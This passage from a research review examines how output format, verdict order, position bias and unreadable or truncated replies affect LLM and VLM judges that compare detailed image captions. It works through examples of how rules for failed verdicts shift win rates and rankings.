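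The prompt asked for the issues in the dialogues, and it seems plausible that listing them led to harsher scores. The researchers did not compare the scores with human ratings, so it is unclear which order was better. The effect also shrank when they removed special rules from the prompt, such as one that prioritized the number of problems over their impact. In a pairwise comparison, judging both captions more harshly would not necessarily change the winner, but it could hurt the longer caption more because it has more text in which to find faults.

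Most studies that did use human ratings favour giving reasons before scores. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024), writing the analysis first gave better results on 85% of the measures, and scores written first did not always match the reasons that followed. *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation* (2023) found slightly worse results when ChatGPT gave its reasons first. ChatGPT's reasons were mostly negative for every text, which pushed the scores down and closer together.

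*A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) found that ChatGPT's ratings agreed better with people's when the prompt asked for a rating followed by an explanation than when it asked for a rating alone. The explanation came after the rating and could not have influenced it, so the improvement must have come from the wording of the prompt. Experiments that change the order of the output fields also change the prompt's wording, which may account for some of their effects.

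In a third paper with the main title *Judging the Judges* (2026), asking for step-by-step reasoning was the most effective single strategy for three judges, from the Claude, GPT and Llama families, in pairwise comparison on LLMBar. LLMBar is a set of answer pairs that test whether a judge can tell which answer follows the instructions.

Few studies compare JSON with free text for judges. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had judges assess whether a model had called the right software tools in the right order. With Qwen3-32B as judge, a JSON prompt raised agreement with an automatic reference by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt. With a different judge assessing different outputs, the JSON prompt was 3.9 points better on easy tasks and 2.4 points better on medium ones, but 0.8 points worse on hard ones. The JSON prompt also contained separate criteria for each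 aspect of the task, so these figures do not isolate the effect of JSON. In Seo's audit of image selection, asking for only a choice, rather than a choice and a ranking, slightly lowered the preference for the first image.

### Images and captions

The experiment most similar to caption comparison had the least consistent results. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) tested VLMs on matching images with captions, placing the explanation either before or after the answer. In one setting, Qwen-VL was right 71.5% of the time when it explained first and 42.5% when it answered first. In another, accuracy was 55.5% with the explanation first and 82.5% with the answer first.

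A second model, LLaVA, nearly always chose the first image. It was right about 95% of the time when the first of two images matched the caption and 0.8% of the time when the second did, whether it gave the explanation or the answer first. It had a similar problem when it chose between captions for one image, with accuracies of 8.5% and 0.7% in one setting. Writing an explanation first evidently does not correct a position bias this strong. Training on 200 examples made LLaVA's results more balanced.

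*Order Matters* (2026), a study of VLM judges that compare sequences of images, also found a preference for the first option. Having the judge analyse the sequences before giving its verdict did not improve results on a subset that tested whether images were in the right order. A model cannot describe a difference in a "reason" field if it does not detect it, and the same would apply to a caption judge that overlooks the missing water bowl.

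Matching tasks have one correct answer, whereas two detailed captions can each be partly right. No published experiment seems to have varied the output format for judges of detailed captions and compared the verdicts with human votes.

### A test with detailed captions

CapArena's human votes would make such an experiment fairly easy. Every judge would see the same pairs of captions, in both orders, with the same criteria and labels in the prompt. Only the output format would change:

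| Format | Compared with | Effect it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Free text, with a marked verdict after the reason | – | – |
| 2. JSON instruction, reason first | Format 1 | Writing in JSON |
| 3. JSON mode, same prompt | Format 2 | The provider's setting |
| 4. Constrained decoding, same prompt | Format 2 | Blocking invalid tokens |
| 5. Constrained decoding, verdict first | Format 4 | The order of the fields |
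| 6. Constrained decoding, verdict only | Format 5 | Asking for an explanation at all |

Researchers should run each prompt at least twice, because some judges change their verdicts even when the format stays the same. Testing a few wordings of each format would show whether an effect depends on one particular prompt, as it did for Claude 3 Haiku. The judges should include a small model, a strong one and one with a reasoning stage that can be switched on and off. For each format, researchers should report agreement with the human votes, the share of verdicts that depend on caption order, the direction of any position bias and the resulting ranking of the captioning models. They should count unreadable replies separately from wrong verdicts.

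An experiment would need about 1,300 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points in how often two formats match the human vote, assuming that exactly one of them matches it on 15% of pairs. CapArena has 6,522 votes. Testing six formats on 1,300 pairs, with two orders and two runs, would take 31,200 calls per judge for one prompt wording and cost about $200 at the price of CapArena-Auto.

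A large share of these pairs should come from captioning models of similar strength. GPT-4o already had trouble matching the human votes on such pairs in CapArena, and according to Fan, a demanding format does the most harm when the task is near the limit of a model's ability.

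## Audits of failed and unreadable verdicts

When a program finds no verdict in a judge's reply, researchers must decide how to treat the comparison, and readers of the results often cannot tell what the researchers decided. Published failure rates range from almost 0% to nearly 100% of replies, sometimes for the same judge under two settings.

None of the audits below covers judges of detailed captions, and some cover models that were answering test questions rather than judging. Their failure rates are therefore weak evidence about caption judges. The causes of failure are more likely to apply, because a program that searches generated text for a label can fail in the same ways whatever the text is about.

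### Replies that run out of tokens

In a pilot for the study of repeated judgments, Ayyagari asked two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to choose A, B or a tie in free text. The program could not read a verdict in about 24% of Gemini's replies, but it could in almost all of Claude's. The immediate cause was that Gemini's failed replies hit the 4,096-token limit before reaching the verdict, which came at the end.

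Explanations for this kind of comparison usually take a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari attributes the very long replies to repetition loops, in which a model repeats the same passage until something stops it. The likely trigger was a reasoning budget of 128 tokens, the smallest the model accepts. The judge might rarely have failed with a normal budget, so the 24% failure rate reflects an unusual configuration more than Gemini 2.5 Pro itself.

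For the main experiment, Ayyagari kept the small budget but imposed a schema that put the explanation before the verdict. At least 99.8% of verdicts were then valid for every judge and benchmark. The reason is not obvious, since a schema does not by itself end a looping reply, but Ayyagari infers that it also steers the model away from loops. The main experiment covered many more answers than the pilot, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the choice of answers alone can't easily explain a drop in invalid verdicts from 24% to nearly zero.

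The pilot's failures also clustered by item. About 76% of Gemini's calls succeeded, yet most items kept at least nine of their ten verdicts. If calls had failed independently of one another, only about 27% of items would have kept that many. A minority of items must therefore account for most of the losses, and one item failed in all ten runs of one order. Ayyagari could not link the failures to any identifiable group of prompts. Resending the same prompt may not help with items that fail repeatedly.

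Output limits can also leave a benchmark with no answer to score. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One benchmark allowed five tokens per answer, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every request returned an error message. The benchmark's program searched these messages for answer letters, and accidental matches gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. Another benchmark ended each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while still reasoning, so its replies were empty and it scored 0%. It scored 85.9% once the researchers removed that rule and allowed enough tokens for the reasoning.

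A generous output limit is a better remedy for truncation than putting the verdict first, which would make the judge choose before comparing the captions. Most services report whether a reply ended by itself or hit the limit, so truncated replies are easy to count.

Truncated captions are harder to notice. Ayyagari limited the answers under comparison to 2,048 tokens, which cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers by a conservative count. The judges still returned readable verdicts on the unfinished answers. Checks on the judge's output would likewise miss a detailed caption cut off mid-sentence, and the judge might penalise the captioning model for a limit the researchers had set.

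### Formats, refusals and empty fields

Models follow some output formats more easily than others. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* compared four formats on 37 models: a verdict at the end of the reply, a verdict in double brackets anywhere in it, a JSON object anywhere in it, and a reply of pure JSON. All but the smallest models were as reliable with double brackets as with JSON surrounded by other text. Putting the verdict at the end gave inconsistent results, and most models could not keep to pure JSON. Each model judged 15 items per format, so a single failure changed its failure rate by almost seven percentage points.

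The two formats that worked let the program search the whole reply for something distinctive. This supports using a marker such as "Verdict:" for a caption judge, as long as the program searches for the marker instead of just reading the last line.

The researchers dropped most models that produced usable JSON in fewer than 90% of replies, which left 30 of the 37. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes omitted a closing bracket or put spaces inside a label. The researchers did not want to lose such a strong model this early, so they made their parser more tolerant for the later tests. That was sensible, but the seven dropped models had been tested only with the stricter parser.

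Later tests showed that failures also depend on the material. With the prompt that contained worked examples, models of up to 32 billion parameters formatted only 74% to 85% of their replies correctly on one dataset, where every entry contained two questions and two answers. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to judge harmful content. Three other models answered "somewhat similar" when the prompt allowed only "similar" and "not similar". These replies are readable, but the prompt had no label for them. A caption judge might similarly write that each caption is better in some respects. It would be reasonable to count that reply as a tie but not a refusal, which is one reason to separate refusals from malformed output, as *JudgeSense* does.

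A reply can also be valid JSON but have empty fields. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on finding errors in code comments in five languages, using four kinds of prompt. Qwen3-VL-235B produced readable JSON in most settings, but with the prompt for step-by-step reasoning, more than 60% of its replies in Polish and more than 80% in Dutch had the right structure and empty fields. It did not have this problem with the other prompts.

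A count of parse failures misses replies that parse but have empty fields, and some of these could be mistaken for judgments. If a judge has to list the differences between two captions, an empty list could mean either that it found none or that it failed to answer. A schema that restricts the verdict to fixed labels rules out an empty verdict, but the explanation can still be blank.

Ordinary parse failures were just as hard to predict. One small judge, gpt-oss-20b, failed on more than 20% of prompts. Katzy and colleagues found slightly more failures outside English but no clear pattern by language or prompt. Within one language, failure rates differed by up to 15 percentage points between prompts. Setting the temperature to 0 and allowing 10,000 tokens per reply was not enough to prevent these failures. A judge that works well with English captions needs to be checked again before it judges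 captions in another language, such as Dutch.

### How the rule for failures changes a score

The clearest example comes from *EHR-BENCH*, a hiring benchmark (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Twelve models had to read 872 pairs of a résumé and a job description, and return a pass or fail verdict with an analysis in JSON. For eleven models, the program could decode at least 97.8% of the replies. For MiniMax-M3, it could decode only 298 (34%), even with a fallback that extracted JSON from surrounding text. The benchmark counted the other 574 verdicts as wrong.

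Yang and colleagues then ran a simple text search that did not need valid JSON. It found exactly one verdict in each of the 872 replies, and 611 of these matched the reference. Their counts are detailed enough to compare three rules:

| Rule for the 574 unreadable replies | MiniMax-M3's accuracy | Rank among 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 27.2% | 12th |
| Leave them out | 79.5% | 7th |
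| Recover the verdict by text search | 70.1% | 9th |

The first rule mostly measures how well the model writes JSON. Leaving out the undecodable replies overstates accuracy by more than nine points, because the decodable replies are not a representative sample. MiniMax-M3 was right on 79.5% of the decodable replies but only 65.2% of the others, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Perhaps harder cases led to longer analyses with more opportunities to break the JSON, though the counts do not show this.

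How a benchmark treats unreadable replies matters more when there are more of them. On one task in Berriche and colleagues' audit, the program recognised only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. The benchmark left out the rest and reported 100.0%. Counting them as wrong would have given 0.2%. When the researchers reran the task with a standardised setup, in which a language model read the answers, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

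Measures of position bias have the same weakness. Shi and colleagues define position consistency as a share of the valid evaluations. One of their judges looks like one of the better ones because its consistency is high, but it failed on 96% of items, so the score describes only the remaining 4%, which may well have been the easiest.

Recovering verdicts is often the best option, but it can go wrong when a reply contains more than one possible verdict. Berriche and colleagues found in their audit that one benchmark's program took the first answer letter in an explanation as the model's choice. On another task, they compared a rule that read only the final line with one that searched the whole reply. The two rules disagreed on 30.4% of the replies in which at least one of them found an answer. In caption judging, a program that takes the first caption mentioned as the verdict would count "Caption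 1 omits the blanket, so Caption 2 is better" as a vote for Caption 1.

A language model can extract the verdict from a reply instead. Berriche and colleagues used one fixed model for this and recorded almost no failures over 486,620 calls (48,662 questions for each of ten models). The low failure rate does not show that the model read every answer correctly, and no method can recover a verdict from a reply that ended before giving one.

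### A thousand comparisons with 240 missing

Suppose a judge compares captions by models X and Y for 1,000 photographs, with no ties. The program can read 760 of the verdicts, and X wins 418 (55%) of those. The other 240 replies are unreadable, about the same share as in Ayyagari's pilot.

| Rule for the 240 unreadable replies | X's win rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 418 / 760 = 55.0% |
| Count each as a tie | 538 / 1,000 = 53.8% |
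| Count each as a loss for X | 418 / 1,000 = 41.8% |
| Count each as a win for X | 658 / 1,000 = 65.8% |

The last two rows show the lowest and highest win rates X could have had if every reply had been readable, 41.8% and 65.8%. The gap between them always equals the failure rate, here 24 points. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the 760 readable verdicts is narrower, about 51.5% to 58.5%, because it assumes that the missing verdicts resemble the readable ones.

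The extreme values are unlikely. X would drop below 50% overall if it won fewer than 82 of the 240 missing comparisons, or about 34%, which is 21 points below its win rate on the readable ones. The corresponding gap in EHR-Bench was about 14 points, so X is probably ahead, though a 21-point gap is possible.

A program can count failures as losses by accident. If it adds a win for X whenever it reads X's label and divides by all 1,000 comparisons, every unreadable reply counts against X. Counting failures as ties pulls every result towards 50% and makes the judge look more undecided than it was, even though it seems more neutral.

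Retrying adds information, which no rule for filling the gaps can do. If a second attempt makes 200 of the 240 unreadable replies readable and X wins 90 of these, X has 508 wins in 960 readable comparisons, or 52.9%. Even if X lost all 40 that are still missing, it would have won 50.8% of the 1,000 comparisons, so the retries are enough to show that X ranks ahead of the other model for this judge and these photographs.

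If the same prompt keeps failing, a retry has to change something. Raising the token limit leaves the question unchanged. Raising the temperature, as CLAIR did for its retries, adds some randomness to the verdict. Rewording the prompt can change the judgment itself, so the retried verdicts would be less comparable with the rest.

### Position bias created by a default

Some programs assign a fixed label when they cannot read a reply. In another EHR-Bench task, an unreadable answer about whether an applicant suits a job counts as "unsuitable". The equivalent for a caption judge would be code that sets the verdict to "A" by default and changes it only if the program finds a different verdict in the reply.

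Suppose a judge has no position bias and would always choose the same caption in both orders. Suppose also that 24% of its replies are unreadable, independently of the order, and that the program records "A" for each of them.

| Replies for one pair | Share of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both readable | 57.8% | Consistent |
| Unreadable when the preferred caption is first | 18.2% | Consistent, because "A" happens to be right |
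| Unreadable when the preferred caption is second | 18.2% | First position wins both times |
| Both unreadable | 5.8% | First position wins both times |

The first position wins both times on 24% of the pairs, exactly the failure rate, and the second position never does. The program alone would give the judge a preference fairness of −0.24 on Shi and colleagues' scale, a stronger preference for the first position than any of their 15 main judges showed.

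Defaulting to the first caption when a verdict is missing also affects the ranking. If X's caption always comes first, X wins all 240 missing comparisons and its win rate rises to 65.8%. If it always comes second, the rate falls to 41.8%. Balancing the order brings the rate back to about 53.8%, the same as counting missing verdicts as ties, but the individual verdicts assigned by default remain arbitrary. An order term in a Bradley-Terry model would treat the default as the judge's real preference for the first caption, and the resulting correction would also apply to the readable verdicts.

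### When long captions fail more often

Failures distort a ranking most when they depend on something that also affects which caption wins. Caption length is a candidate, because long captions use more of the judge's tokens and give it more text to quote, which can break the JSON.

In the example, suppose X writes short captions and Y writes long ones. Of the 1,000 photographs, 600 show simple scenes. All the verdicts on these are readable, and X wins 370. The other 400 show crowded scenes, for which Y's captions are especially long. The judge fails on 240 of these, and X wins only 48 of the remaining 160, or 30%. The totals are the same as before, 418 wins in 760 readable comparisons.

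If X would also have won 30% of the 240 missing comparisons, it gains 72 wins, for a total of 490 of 1,000, and Y is slightly better. Leaving out the failures gave X 55% because it removed most of the photographs on which Y does well. Adding more photographs of the same kind would not correct this, because comparisons on crowded scenes would keep failing.

A researcher who knows which comparisons failed can correct for this by calculating the win rate separately for each kind of scene and weighting the results by the original number of photographs:

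0.6 × 61.7% + 0.4 × 30% = 49%

The correction assumes that, within the crowded scenes, the missing comparisons resemble the readable ones. This is a weaker assumption than expecting the same across all 1,000 photographs, but it could still be wrong if the judge failed on the longest captions. Rerunning the failed comparisons with a higher token limit is safer.

### What an evaluation should report

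The raw replies matter most, because other people can apply a different rule to them. Berriche and colleagues distinguish problems that they could examine by rescoring stored replies from those that required new ones. Checking for an overly strict parser or a misleading denominator only requires rescoring, which takes almost no effort, but truncation requires new replies because the missing text was never generated.

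The failure rate should appear separately for each judge, each captioning model and each order, with truncated replies, refusals and other failures counted apart. For X and Y, such a report might look like this:

| Order | Comparisons | Readable | Truncated | Refused | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 500 | 410 | 74 | 4 | 12 |
| X second | 500 | 350 | 134 | 3 | 13 |

Most of the failures come from the token limit, so a rerun with a higher limit should recover many of them. The table also shows that X now comes first more often than Y in the readable comparisons. If the two were equally good and the judge picked the first caption 90% of the time, X would therefore win 53.2% of these comparisons. Averaging X's win rates from the two orders would bring the figure back to 50%.

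Researchers should also state their rule for handling failures, and choose it before they see the ranking. In Berriche and colleagues' audit of eight benchmarks, only one documented which answers belong in the denominator. If the failure rate is more than a few percent, researchers should report the lowest and highest possible win rates alongside the main result.

Ayyagari's paper is a useful model for reporting small numbers of missing verdicts. Its first version gave the main experiment's parse error rate as 0%. The revised version lists the gaps, including 25 of 50,000 verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 94 of 50,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and explains that the calculations exclude them. The experiment also stopped automatically if more than 1% of replies were unreadable in the first run, or more than 0.5% in any later run. A caption evaluation could use the same safeguard, with a separate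 limit for the longest captions so that a low overall failure rate does not hide their failures.
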